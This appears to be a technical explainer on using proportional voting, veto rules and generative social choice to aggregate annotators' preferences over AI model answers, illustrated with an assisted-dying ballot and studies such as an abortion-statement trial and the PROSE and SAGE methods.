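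Becker and Frank propose measuring the largest group of voters who all approve the same candidate but approve nothing on the list, and making that group as small as possible. On the assisted-dying ballot, the group has four members for A, B and C, two for A, B and D, and none for A, D and E, so the list with the widest coverage is best by this measure. The common rules do badly by it on some ballots. Finding the best list is NP-hard, but checking a given list is fast. A developer could therefore report the size of the largest such group with any list. Readers would learn more from this than from a statement that the list satisfies justified representation.

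In real elections, these requirements can rule out very little or almost everything. Boehmer and colleagues estimated what share of all possible lists would pass in 360 elections. In 56 of them, at most 5% of lists satisfied EJR+, but in many others nearly all did. Lists that pass can also be very different from each other. In 329 of 369 elections, they found two lists that both provided justified representation but shared no projects. A developer who advertises a list as representative may therefore have been able to choose an entirely different list that met the same standard.

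### The core, and a certificate for it

Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that every election has at least one list in the core, which had been an open question. They also gave a reasonably fast method for finding such a list. Software has formally checked the existence proof.

Their proof uses a system of payments that works as a certificate. Each annotator has one unit of money and divides it between payments to listed candidates they approve and a reserve. The list is in the core if the money can be divided so that three conditions hold:

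- No annotator pays any candidate more than they keep in reserve.
- The supporters of each unlisted candidate hold less than n/k in reserve between them.
- No listed candidate receives more than n/k.

For the list A, B and D, each supporter of the overviews can pay 1/3 to A and 1/3 to B and keep 1/3. Each of D's supporters can pay 1/2 to D and keep 1/2, and E's supporters keep everything. A, B and D then receive two units each, C's supporters have two units left, and so do E's supporters. All these amounts are below four, so the list is in the core.

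To see why the certificate works, suppose a group wanted to replace the list with a different set of t candidates. Every member would have to gain more approved candidates than they lost. Since a reserve is at least as large as any payment, each member could direct at least one full unit to the new set by moving payments from lost candidates to new ones and using the reserve for the extra one. But under the conditions, each candidate in the new set can receive at most n/k, and unlisted candidates must receive less than n/k. The group must therefore have fewer than t · n/k members, which is too few to claim t places.

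The list A, B and C fails the certificate's second condition because D's four supporters approve nothing on it and so have four units left unspent.

The new method is less useful for very short lists. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for lists of up to eight items, at least one of the lists with the highest PAV score is always in the core. The new method is more useful for longer lists, such as a constitution of 75 principles, which that result doesn't cover and for which PAV is hard to compute exactly.

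A list is harder to compute if it must also be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other list gives some annotator more approved items without giving anyone fewer. PAV always produces a list that is Pareto optimal and provides justified representation, but Dong (2026) proved in *Jointly Satisfying Pareto Optimality and Justified Representation is NP-Hard* that no fast method can always find such a list unless P = NP. ChatGPT Astra found the first version of the proof, which Dong checked and rewrote. With a few dozen candidates, a developer can usually compute PAV exactly and get both properties.

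People might still prefer a lottery. Peters and colleagues report a newly discovered ballot on which every list that provides justified representation is worse than some lottery over lists, because the lottery gives some annotators more approved items on average and gives nobody fewer. The paper also shows that no lottery can raise every annotator's average by more than about 35% over PAV.

### When to fix the length

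The length of the list decides which groups can claim a place. On the ballot, the quota falls as the list grows:

| Places | Quota | Places that groups can claim | List under PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | None | One overview |
| 2 | 6 | One overview | One overview, D |
| 3 | 4 | One overview, D | Two overviews, D |
| 4 | 3 | Two overviews, D | Two overviews, D, and a tie between E and the third overview |

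E's supporters would need a list of six to have a claim, and there are only five candidates. In a real Warsaw election that Boehmer and colleagues studied, adding one place to the list sharply changed the share of acceptable lists. They advise researchers to choose the length more carefully than they usually do. A developer should probably calculate the list for several lengths and see which groups gain or lose a place.

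A fixed length makes sense when something outside the vote limits it, such as the number of bullet points in a reply or the number of models a company can afford to run. It also gives the quota a definite meaning. When no such limit exists, Lackner and Maly see little reason to insist on an exact number. They set four requirements for a rule that decides the length from the votes:

- It treats all voters alike.
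- It treats all candidates alike.
- It never lists a candidate while leaving out one with more approvals.
- Two candidates with the same number of approvals are either both listed or both left out.

On the assisted-dying ballot, the last two allow only four lists: an empty one, A to C, A to D, and all five answers. D can't go on the list unless all three overviews (A, B and C) do, which rules out proportional lists. Lackner and Maly accept this because they want to be fair to the best candidates, whereas proportional rules are designed to be fair to groups of voters.

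Within these limits, a rule only has to decide where to stop. Three of the rules that Lackner and Maly discuss give the following results:

| Where the rule stops | List on the ballot |
|---|---|
| After the candidates with more than half the highest number of approvals | A, B, C, D |
| As soon as the listed candidates have more than half of all approvals | A, B, C |
| After a candidate with more approvals than the next two combined | A, B, C, D |

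The first is useful when annotators approve few candidates, because it compares each candidate's approvals with those of the most popular candidate rather than with the number of voters.

A developer who wants a flexible length and protection for minorities could set the size of the smallest group that must be represented. With a minimum of four annotators, the developer repeatedly adds the candidate that covers the most uncovered people, and stops when no remaining candidate would cover at least four more. On the ballot, this gives one overview and D. Each addition covers at least four new people, so the list can have at most three items. This rule avoids a superfluous second overview and an item that only two people approve, but it leaves E's supporters unrepresented.

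### A shortlist for a later decision

Sometimes a second vote, a user or the developer will then choose from the list, so a good list is one that leads to a good choice. Elkind, Han and Xia (2026), in *Shortlisting*, point out that choosing such a list differs from choosing a representative one. They name RLHF as an example, because a language model first produces a few of its many possible outputs and people then judge only those.

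In the main example, a group of four people shortlists four of five projects and then funds two of those. Each person has a different favourite among projects 1 to 4, and project 5 is everyone's second choice. A shortlist in the core must contain the four favourites and leave out project 5, because each person is a quarter of the group and can claim one of the four places.

The group now has to fund two of the four favourites, say projects 1 and 2. The two people who wanted projects 3 and 4 would both prefer project 5 to either of the funded projects. They are half the group and can claim one of the two places, so the result isn't in the core when judged against all five projects. Only a pair that includes project 5 would be in the core. The shortlist was fair by the usual standard, but it leaves out project 5, so the group can't make a fair final decision from it.

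Elkind and colleagues therefore suggest judging a shortlist by whether the final decision has the desired property according to people's preferences over all the original candidates. They call this recovery. If the 12 annotators will pick one answer about assisted dying by approval voting, any shortlist with an overview passes, because an overview would have won a direct vote. If each user will pick their own answer, the shortlist needs to contain something for as many users as possible, which Chamberlin–Courant provides.

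The five-project example also shows that the result depends on what annotators count as acceptable. If the four people approve only their favourites, project 5 gets no approvals. If they also approve their second choices, project 5 gets four approvals and every other project gets one, so approval voting puts it first. A question with a lower bar for approval is therefore more likely to keep compromises on the shortlist.

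Recovery isn't enough by itself. In another example from Elkind and colleagues, a shortlist leaves out a project that half the voters approve. The final winner is the same as in a direct vote, but the project's supporters may well feel manipulated and stop taking part. A longer shortlist reduces both problems but gives people more to read. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, volunteers and officials reduce more than 1,000 budget proposals to about 20 before residents vote. Elkind and colleagues present their paper as a call for research and don't offer a rule that guarantees recovery. For now, a developer would have to test a shortlist by simulating the later decision with a sample of complete ballots.

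### Matching the rule to the purpose

The choice of rule depends mostly on how the assistant will use the list. Coverage suits a merged reply, where a second overview is wasted. If the assistant shows one item at random, the number of places each kind of item gets matters. A list of two overviews and D would show an overview two thirds of the time, although only half the annotators approve of one. A list of one overview, D and E would show E a third of the time, although only a sixth of annotators approve of it. If the whole list applies to everyone, as with a constitution, *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) argues that objections may matter more than inclusion, and approval ballots don't record them.

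| Purpose | Rule | List on the ballot | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Threshold, or approval voting if the length is fixed | A, B, C (threshold of one half) | Large minorities may get nothing, and near-duplicates can fill the list |
| Coverage | Chamberlin–Courant, using the greedy method if there are many candidates | One overview, D, E | Group size doesn't count, so an item may have very few supporters |
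| Proportional share | PAV, or equal shares if there are many candidates or people want to see what their vote achieved | Two overviews, D | Groups below the quota may get nothing, near-duplicates can take places, and annotators can sometimes gain by hiding an approval |
| Shortlist for a later decision | A low threshold, checked against the decision that follows | A, B, C, D (threshold of one third) | People have more to read, and nothing guarantees that the best compromise is included |

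## Handling behaviours that one group wants and another rejects

Proportional approval voting puts D, the answer that declines and points to sources, on the assisted-dying list, although eight of the 12 annotators don't approve it. Approval ballots don't show how many of the eight object to it.

### Not approving and objecting

The developer can find out who objects by letting annotators mark each candidate as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. *Proportionality in Committee Selection with Negative Feelings* (2021) traces three-way ballots back to Condorcet in 1793, and cites the argument that they represent voters' feelings more accurately than approval ballots. If one of the eight objects to D, a list that includes D seems fair, but if six object, more people reject D than want it.

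The question should also separate people who don't want an answer for themselves from people who think the assistant shouldn't give it to anyone. Only the second objection is a reason to withhold the answer from people who want it.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses ballots on which each person ranks the candidates and marks which ones they accept. One of its datasets, CoVal, covers 319 cases in which annotators ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. In 175 cases, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone. Conflicts like the one over D may therefore be less common than our ballot suggests, although flagging was optional and some annotators may not have flagged answers they found unacceptable.

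### The proportional veto

The developer then needs a rule for how many objections remove a candidate. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, recommend veto rules when the main concern is to spare minorities an outcome they find untenable. The best-known version, which Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, gives each group vetoes in proportion to its size. A group of t annotators may strike out this many of the m candidates, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

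⌈tm/n⌉ − 1

Subtracting one ensures that at least one answer is left even if all 12 annotators act together, since they may strike only four of the five. The six who approve the overviews may strike two (6 × 5/12 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3, minus one), and they strike D and E. D's four supporters may strike one answer, but their approvals don't show which overview they like least, so all three overviews survive. The veto therefore removes the answer that a proportional list has to include. Both methods give groups power in proportion to their size, but a proportional list lets them add candidates and the veto lets them remove candidates.

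Near-duplicates also affect this result. If the developer merges the overviews, only three candidates remain, and the same six people may strike only one of D and E.

With full rankings, the other annotators can use their vetoes as well. Suppose the 12 rank the answers like this:

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | D, E, A, B, C |
| 2 | E, D, A, B, C |

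The supporters of D and E now agree that B and C are the worst answers, and together these six people are enough to strike both. The overviews' supporters strike D and E, which leaves only A. That is a reasonable compromise if the assistant will give a single answer.

A developer who has only approvals shouldn't invent rankings from them, because the winner can be a behaviour that nobody approves. In *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) give an example with four candidates, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three voters. The first voter approves *b* and *c*, the second *b* and *d*, and the third *c* and *d*. If each voter's ranking happens to put *a* third and the other unapproved candidate last, the voters strike *d*, *c* and *b*, and *a* wins.

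The paper's alternative gives more weight to flexible voters, on the reasoning that people who accept most candidates probably have serious objections to the rest. Someone who approves a share f of the candidates counts as 1/(1 − f) voters. On our ballot, however, the overviews' supporters would count as 2.5 voters each and everyone else as 1.25, only because the developer sampled three versions of one answer. The paper acknowledges this problem, using the example of a party that runs 20 candidates against a party that runs two. It also proves that, for lists of two or more, the best possible guarantee for flexible voters can conflict with justified representation.

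### Deciding what people can tolerate

Dong and colleagues use the veto to decide which candidates have society's consent, and leave the final choice until later. They adapt Moulin's rule so that nobody can help veto a candidate they approve of. Any number of candidates may pass, including none.

On CoVal, this rule accepted an answer that fewer than half the annotators approved in 52 of the 319 cases. A simple majority threshold avoids that, but in 50 cases it accepted an answer that a group of objectors had enough veto power to strike. A third rule, the approval-weighted veto core, avoided both errors in every case. It compares the size of the objecting group, t, with the number of people who approve the candidate, s. The group may strike a candidate that none of its members approves if

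t/s > 1 − b

where b is the share of all candidates that every member prefers to it. Every candidate that survives has the approval of at least half the annotators.

This extra power can empty the list. With the rankings above, the overviews' supporters strike D because 6/4 is more than 1 − 3/5, and they strike E in the same way. D's four supporters all prefer D and E to A, and 4/6 is more than 1 − 2/5, so they strike A. They can strike B and C too. The developer learns from an empty list that none of the five answers has broad consent, but the assistant still has to respond to the user.

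### Lists that apply to everyone as a whole

*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* distinguishes between options people can ignore and options that bind everyone. Guests at a buffet can skip the dishes they dislike, so each group only needs to find something to eat. But if a university department adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students, every member has to follow all ten, so objections matter more. The same may be true of a model's constitution. A merged reply is harder to classify, because users can skip a bullet point, but the paper warns that proportional inclusion may force contradictory points into a joint statement.

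The paper adapts Moulin's veto to lists of k candidates. A group may strike ℓ candidates if it has more than ℓ · n/(m − k + 1) members. Suppose everyone in the group prefers every candidate in a set Y to every candidate in a set X. Of the m − |Y| candidates outside Y, the group could strike ℓ, so the list may contain at most m − |Y| − ℓ candidates from X, or none if that number is negative.

On our ballot, n/(m − k + 1) = 12/3 = 4, so a group of six may strike one candidate instead of two. With the rankings above, the overviews' supporters strike E and the other six annotators strike C. The only possible list is A, B and D, the same kind of list that proportional approval voting produces.

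A change in one group's preferences could break this agreement. If the overviews' supporters disliked D more than E, they would strike D, and the only possible list would be A, B and E. D's four supporters would then approve nothing on the list, although they meet the quota. No list would satisfy both this veto requirement and justified representation, so the developer would have to decide which matters more.

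The paper proves that a list satisfying the veto requirement always exists, and describes a simple way to find one. The developer reverses every ranking and uses the single transferable vote, an established proportional method, to elect the m − k candidates to discard. In this example, E and C each come first on six reversed ballots, above the quota of four, so the developer discards both. Checking whether a given list satisfies the requirement for every possible group is computationally hard, but it is fast to check for one particular group or one particular set of candidates, which may be enough for an audit.

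### From answers to policies

A model can also give different answers at different times, so *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules to whole policies. Each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a geometric shape, and the volume of a region replaces the number of candidates in it. An annotator approves a policy if they prefer it to at least a set share of the volume. A group of t of the n annotators can block a policy if some region with more than 1 − t/n of the volume contains only policies that they all prefer to that policy.

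Suppose the assistant chooses at random between an overview, declining and an opinion, and each annotator only cares how often it gives the answer they approve. The possible policies form a triangle, in which a share (1 − x)² of the area gives a particular answer more often than x. A group can block any policy for which (1 − x)² is greater than 1 − t/n, so each answer has a minimum frequency:

| Group | Size | Minimum frequency of its answer |
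|---|---|---|
| Overviews' supporters | 6 | 1 − √(1/2) ≈ 29% |
| D's supporters | 4 | 1 − √(2/3) ≈ 18% |
| E's supporters | 2 | 1 − √(5/6) ≈ 9% |

Groups can also act together, which adds further limits. A policy that gives an overview half the time, declines a third of the time and gives an opinion the remaining sixth meets all the limits. A policy that always gives an overview fails because D's supporters block it. Letting groups veto policies therefore protects D, which the veto over single answers removed. The numbers still depend on how the developer counts near-duplicates. If the overviews count as three separate answers, the minimum for D falls from 18% to about 10%.

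Alamdari and colleagues show that a computer can find a policy in the veto core reasonably fast. Each of the n annotators in turn removes the region of policies they like least, about 1/n of the total volume. Approval is harder to apply. There is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 37% of the alternatives, but finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard if annotators approve only policies they prefer to more than 87.5% of the alternatives.

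The researchers tested several rules, though not the veto, on simulated decisions about which of five warehouses to monitor. With five people who each cared about one warehouse, maximising total reward produced a Gini index of 0.44, where zero means everyone does equally well. Approval with a bar of 90% reduced it to 0.08. The simulation had 243 situations and six actions. The paper says that going beyond thousands of people, situations or actions will take better algorithms, which language models would need because they face vastly more situations.

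### Removing contested candidates first

A developer could remove candidates that draw too many objections, then apply a proportional rule to the rest. This is attractive because every item on the list then has to be defensible by itself, and people may accept another group's item more readily if they know that few people strongly object to it.

A large group can remove everything a smaller one wants. If six annotators object to D and the bar for removal is one half, D is removed. Its supporters approve none of the remaining answers, so they are no longer entitled to a place on the list, and a list of three overviews provides justified representation on the reduced ballot. The developer can guard against this by setting a high bar, such as two thirds, and by testing the final list against the original ballot. If four people still approve nothing on it, the developer should report that.

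The filter should also count objections rather than missing approvals. Eight of the 12 annotators don't approve D, so a two-thirds bar on missing approvals would remove it. If vetoes count towards a group's fair share of influence, a group may get credit for vetoing a candidate that has no supporters and would have lost anyway. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) points out this problem and addresses it by ignoring such vetoes.

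### Preferring candidates that link groups

Two lists can be equally proportional and still divide people differently. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (Dong, Bullinger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four voters and a list of four candidates. One list has two candidates that voters 1 and 3 approve and two that voters 2 and 4 approve. Another has one candidate for each of those pairs, one that voters 1 and 2 approve, and one that voters 3 and 4 approve. Every voter approves two candidates on either list, but only the second list connects all four voters. The paper proposes counting the pairs of voters who both approve the same listed candidate, or who are connected through a chain of such pairs.

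On our ballot, nobody approves answers from more than one group, so no selection can link annotators across groups. A, D and E link 22 pairs of annotators, A, B and D link 21, and the three overviews link 15, but every pair lies within a single group. If the developer adds F, the bland reply that all 12 annotators approve, it links all 66 pairs. A rule that rewards links may therefore favour answers that say very little. It can also weaken proportionality. In the worst case, a rule that guarantees half the maximum number of linked pairs can guarantee at most half of full proportionality on the paper's scale.

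Using links only to break ties avoids the second problem, and in the four-voter example it would select the better list without any trade-off. To avoid blandness, someone has to write better candidates.

### Letting the behaviour depend on the context

The assistant can behave differently in different settings. A hospital helpline might decline to give an opinion and instead point to sources, while a debating tool gives an opinion with reasons. Supporters of D and supporters of E could then each get the answer they want somewhere, without imposing it on everyone else. This is usually cheaper than training a separate model for each group.

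Adapting answers to individual users doesn't help people who object to an answer wherever it appears. Someone who fears that an assistant's opinion could put pressure on a vulnerable patient won't be reassured by never seeing that opinion themselves. Adapting also requires the developer to guess what users believe, and the guess may be wrong or intrusive.

A developer can resolve some of these disagreements by tying the behaviour to a setting that the user or the organisation running the service chooses openly. The ballot can also ask annotators whether they object to the behaviour only in their own use or in everyone's. The setting can resolve objections about personal use, but objections about everyone's use need a filter or a prohibition.

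### Keeping some prohibitions outside the vote

Suppose a sixth candidate, G, gives instructions for a lethal dose, and four of the 12 annotators approve it. Those four meet the quota, so a proportional rule could give G a place. The ballots record what annotators accept, but not the harm to people who never voted. Removing G beforehand also saves vetoes. With six candidates, the overviews' supporters may still strike only two, so if they strike G, they can't also remove both D and E.

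However, whoever writes the prohibitions can overrule any vote. A developer could call an answer it finds embarrassing dangerous, leaving annotators to choose among answers the developer already likes. Three limits would make this harder. Prohibitions should cover only severe harm, the developer should publish them with reasons before collecting ballots, and a representative group should be able to reject them. For assisted dying, these limits would allow a ban on dosage instructions, but not a ban on giving an opinion with reasons just because most annotators dislike it.

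## Making a list of newly written answers

The voting rules described so far can only choose among answers that already exist. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced an approach of the same name, in which a language model writes candidate answers during the vote and a voting procedure decides which to keep. The paper's example of a vote limited to fixed options is the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered the status quo or a clean break, although something in between might have had far more support.

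No annotator has rated a newly written answer, so the model that writes it must also predict each annotator's rating from what that person has written and rated before. Fish and colleagues first prove what the procedure achieves if the model writes answers and predicts ratings perfectly, then measure how close a real model comes.

### Two kinds of query

In this section, uᵢ(y) is annotator i's rating of a text y. The procedure can ask the model two things:

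- A discriminative query names an annotator i and a text y. The model returns its prediction of uᵢ(y).
- A generative query names a group S and a number r. The model writes the text whose r-th highest rating within S is as high as possible.

If r is the size of the whole group, the generative query looks for the text whose lowest rating from anyone in the group is as high as possible. If r is 1, it looks for the text that gets the highest rating from any one person. To make a list, the procedure sets r to the quota, n/k. With 12 annotators and three places, r is four, so the query looks for a text that some four people would all rate highly.

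### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues match each annotator to one item on the list. Every item gets n/k annotators, rounded up or down, so one bland answer can't represent everybody.

Write ω(i) for the item matched to annotator i. A list satisfies balanced justified representation if there is a matching for which no group S, text y and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

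- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(y) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

If a group is large enough to claim a place and could agree on some text y at a given rating, the list must include an item that at least one member rates that highly. The text y can be any possible text, even one nobody has written. Because the condition applies to every subgroup of quota size, fewer than n/k members of a like-minded group, however large, can end up below the rating they could have agreed on.

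Suppose all 12 annotators rate F, the short reply they all approve, at 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, and D's four supporters rate D at 6 and the overviews at 0. The list of F and two overviews fails, because D would give all four of its supporters a 6 and nothing on the list gives them more than a 3. With approvals instead of ratings, the same list would pass, since we could match F to D's four supporters and count them as satisfied.

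### Building the list one group at a time

1. Start with all the annotators and an empty list.
2. Use a generative query to write the text that n/k of the remaining annotators can all rate most highly, and add it to the list.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k remaining annotators who rate the text highest. Match them to it and remove them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has k texts.

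Suppose the first text on the assisted-dying question is an overview, and the procedure removes four of its six supporters. The second text declines and points to sources, so the procedure removes D's four supporters. Two people who wanted an overview and two who wanted an opinion remain. None of the original five answers suits all four, but a model might write one that sets out both sides and then gives an opinion with reasons. If all four accept it, everyone has an answer they accept.

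The two people who wanted an opinion are too few to be entitled to a place on the list, so balanced justified representation doesn't require this text. The procedure generates it only because a place is left. If the last four people have little in common, the result may be a vague text that none of them likes much.

Fish and colleagues prove that the procedure always satisfies balanced justified representation if both queries are perfect. Suppose a group of at least n/k people all rate some text at θ or more, but each of them was assigned a text they rate below θ. The whole group was still present at the start of the round in which its first member left, so a text that n/k people rated at θ or more was available. The generative query finds the best such text, so everyone who left in that round must have rated theirs at θ or more. At least one of them belonged to the group, which contradicts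 the assumption.

### How many people fit in a prompt

A generative query has to include information about everyone in the group, and a model can read only a limited amount at once. Fish and colleagues show that if a query can cover at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people, slightly fewer than the quota, no procedure can guarantee even ordinary justified representation, however many queries it makes. Even if each query covers an eighth of the annotators, any procedure still needs at least (2/k) · e^(n/(12k)) queries for that guarantee, which is about 97 million for 2,400 annotators and a list of ten.

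These proofs use contrived populations in which almost every small group has a text that only its members like. Real opinions probably have more structure. Fish and colleagues quantify that structure with the VC dimension, d, a standard measure of complexity in learning theory. Here d is the size of the largest group in which every subgroup has some text that its members, and no one else in the group, rate above a threshold. If opinions vary along three scales and people prefer texts close to their own position, d is 4.

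When d is finite, each generative query needs only a random sample of on the order of k⁴(d + log(k/δ)) people, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The sample doesn't grow with the number of annotators, so the method could in principle be used for a whole country. But doubling the length of the list makes the required sample at least 16 times larger.

### The trial on abortion

An updated version of the paper reports a trial from August 2024. Fish and colleagues recruited 100 US residents through Prolific, with quotas for gender and voting behaviour in the 2020 election. Participants answered four open questions about abortion and summarised their position in three sentences. They also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained their ratings.

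To test the discriminative query, the researchers gave GPT-4o a participant's answers and four of their five ratings, then had it predict the fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. This fell to 83.3% when the ratings came from two people rating the same statement, which is the comparison the procedure uses to decide which participants to remove along with a text.

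GPT-4o was poor at picking out people who could agree, but much better at writing a statement for a group it was given. The researchers therefore formed the groups with a clustering algorithm, had the model write a statement for each, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. They tested the writing on random groups of four participants. In 61.1% of the groups, the generated statement's lowest predicted rating was higher than that of any of the four members' own statements. The equivalent figure for an average participant's statement would be 20%. The ratings were the model's own predictions, so the result doesn't show that real readers would agree.

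Of the five statements on the final list, three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements and five more that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original participants' answers. For each list, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

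| Ratings by the 100 new participants | List from the procedure | List from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared objection | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who all rated a statement from the other list higher than any of them rated their own. It would take at least 20 such people to violate balanced justified representation, and both lists have far fewer. However, the researchers could only check the ten statements people had rated, and a larger group might have preferred a statement that was never written.

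Of the 100 people, 84 gave one of the top two ratings, which is a strong result for five statements on such a divisive subject. But a list from a single prompt did nearly as well, with 78, and matching people to statements after they had rated them inflates both results. The trial is good evidence that a model can write statements in which most people recognise their views, but much weaker evidence that the voting procedure is responsible for the result.

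### A budget of words

Fixing the number of texts doesn't limit how much people have to read, and it counts every text equally, whatever its length. In a follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number with a budget of B words. Each of the n annotators controls B/n words, so a text of c words needs at least c · n/B supporters.

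If the answers to the assisted-dying question can total 120 words, each of the 12 annotators controls ten of them. The overviews' supporters can claim 60 words, D's supporters 40 and E's supporters 20. E's two supporters are too few to get one of three places, but under a word limit they can have a short text, if 20 words are enough to give an opinion with reasons.

The procedure starts with the highest rating. For each length it tries, it generates a text that as many of the remaining people as possible would rate at that level. If enough people would, it adds the text to the list and removes the supporters counted toward the required number. When no more texts qualify, it lowers the required rating by one point and tries again.

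Boehmer and colleagues also allow for mistakes. They suppose that the model makes errors of limited size:

- Its predictions of ratings are off by at most β points.
- The texts it writes attract at least a share γ of the supporters that the best text would attract, at ratings up to δ points lower.
- It overlooks texts longer than a share μ of the permitted length.

The guarantee then weakens in two ways. A group must be 1/(γμ) times as large before it can object, and its members' matched texts must fall more than 2β + δ points below the rating they could have agreed on. For example, if β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, a group must be about 39% larger, and it cannot object to a shortfall of two points or less. No procedure can improve on the 2β + δ bound.

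This guarantee can be weak, because β is the model's largest error for any person and any text. The average error in the abortion trial was already 0.93 points on a seven-level scale. If the model were wrong by three points even once, the guarantee would allow a loss of six points, which is the full range of the scale, so it would rule out nothing.

To test the method, Boehmer and colleagues built a system called PROSE. They ran it on three sets of 80 patients' drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each run had a budget of about 160 words. The table compares PROSE with a single prompt that contained everyone's text.

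| Dataset | Average score, PROSE | Average score, single prompt | Violations, PROSE | Violations, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control, only extreme and middle ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

Scores run from 1 to 6. Violations are the share of 100 alternative texts that a large enough group would have preferred, as the requirement defines it. A single such text makes a list fail, so all four PROSE lists fail the exact version of the requirement, though by much less than the other lists. No patient or resident saw the texts. GPT-4o did the scoring with a more elaborate prompt than the one PROSE used, but the scoring and PROSE could still share the same blind spots.

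*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tested single common-ground statements against the proportional veto, using opinions that ChatGPT generated for a range of personas. Statements written by a language model generally came close to meeting this standard. But when the model wasn't tuned to the population, its statements did significantly worse than those the paper's algorithm chose from a sample of existing texts.

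### Simulation-augmented generation

PROSE took between 31 and 65 minutes to produce each list and read between 9.6 and 25.4 million tokens (pieces of words). That is acceptable for a public consultation but too slow for a chatbot that has to answer within seconds. Simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), which merges responses from simulated individuals into one reply, is meant for chatbots. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* proposes it for questions about what people should do or think, where a model might otherwise steer users towards its own conclusion. The model picks a suitable population to simulate, which the user may be able to change, and shows the user whom it simulated and how representative the reply is.

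Kraiczy and colleagues' theory covers how to choose which k simulated people to ask. It requires a version of proportional justified representation for graded opinions. For any response that isn't on the list and any group of at least ℓ · n/k people who all value it at t or more, the list must contain at least ℓ responses that are each valued at t or more by at least one member of the group.

K-means, a common clustering method, can fail to represent groups in proportion to their size. Suppose four of six people hold exactly the same view, the other two each hold a different one, and the list has three places. K-means finds three clusters and picks one person from each. The four people who agree get one place, but they are two thirds of the population and should get two.

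Kraiczy and colleagues instead give each person one unit of imaginary money, as in the method of equal shares, and gradually lower the threshold for approval. When the people who approve a response have n/k units left between them, the response goes on the list and they pay for it.

Doing this directly would mean generating a response from all 1,000 simulations. To save time, the procedure uses a small model to predict where each person's response would fall in an embedding space, in which people tend to agree with responses close to their own. It picks ten people based on these predictions, and the full simulation writes responses only for them. Each response expresses one person's view. Unlike the generative query, SAGE does not search for a text that a whole group could share, so any common ground has to come from merging the responses afterwards.

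The guarantee depends on two errors, both angles in this space. The angle α is the largest gap between a simulated response and the real person's view, and η is the small model's largest error in predicting a simulated response. If everyone in a large enough group is within an angle b of some response, the list contains the group's share of responses within b + 2α + 4η of at least one member. A response's value to a person is the cosine of the angle between them. With b = 20°, α = 10° and η = 5°, the total is 60°, so at least one member is guaranteed a value of only 0.50, although some response would give everyone in the group at least 0.94.

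The pool of simulations can be small compared with the population. For a population of N people, a random sample of

n = log(2kN/δ) / (2ε²)

is enough, where δ is the chance of failure and ε is the extra share of the population that a group needs before it has a claim. For eight billion people, a list of ten, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.04, n is about 9,000. A group then needs 14% of the population for one place instead of 10%. The theorem also allows the angle to grow fourfold, even with perfect simulations. A group within 20° of a response is sure only of one within 80° of some member, which has a value of 0.17. A typical result may be far better, but the proof doesn't promise it.

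Kraiczy and colleagues tested the selection on simulations of Reddit users who judge personal disputes and of 310 participants in a discussion of US campus protests. For every list length from three to ten, their method met the requirement more often than k-means or a random choice. All three did worse on longer lists, which must represent smaller groups. The test measured only how well the ten responses represented the other simulations, so α, the gap between the simulations and real people, remains unknown.

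One of their examples also shows how the choice of k affects what users read. About 80% of the simulated participants agreed that pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors when investing. With four places, a group needs 25% of participants to be guaranteed one, so the remaining fifth was too small. A user could therefore get a reply that satisfies the requirement but contains no objection.

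### Can a model predict what people accept?

A group that barely meets the quota can lose its place on the list because of one wrong prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that one of D's four supporters would like an overview, the procedure may remove that person along with the overviews' supporters. The three who remain are then too few to get a text of their own.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a study that simulated about 1,000 real people. Stephen Downes quotes its main result, that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would match about 68%. Accuracy also varied less between racial and ideological groups than it did for simulations given only demographic descriptions. This supports asking annotators to explain their views at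 length, as Fish and colleagues did, rather than guessing them from age, sex and income.

More information about each person doesn't remove the gaps. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) studied simulations built on extensive data about each person and still found systematic differences in accuracy between demographic groups. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews research on simulated consumers and cites industry tests in which accuracy fell as the target group became narrower. This is a serious problem for proportional lists because small groups are closest to losing their claim.

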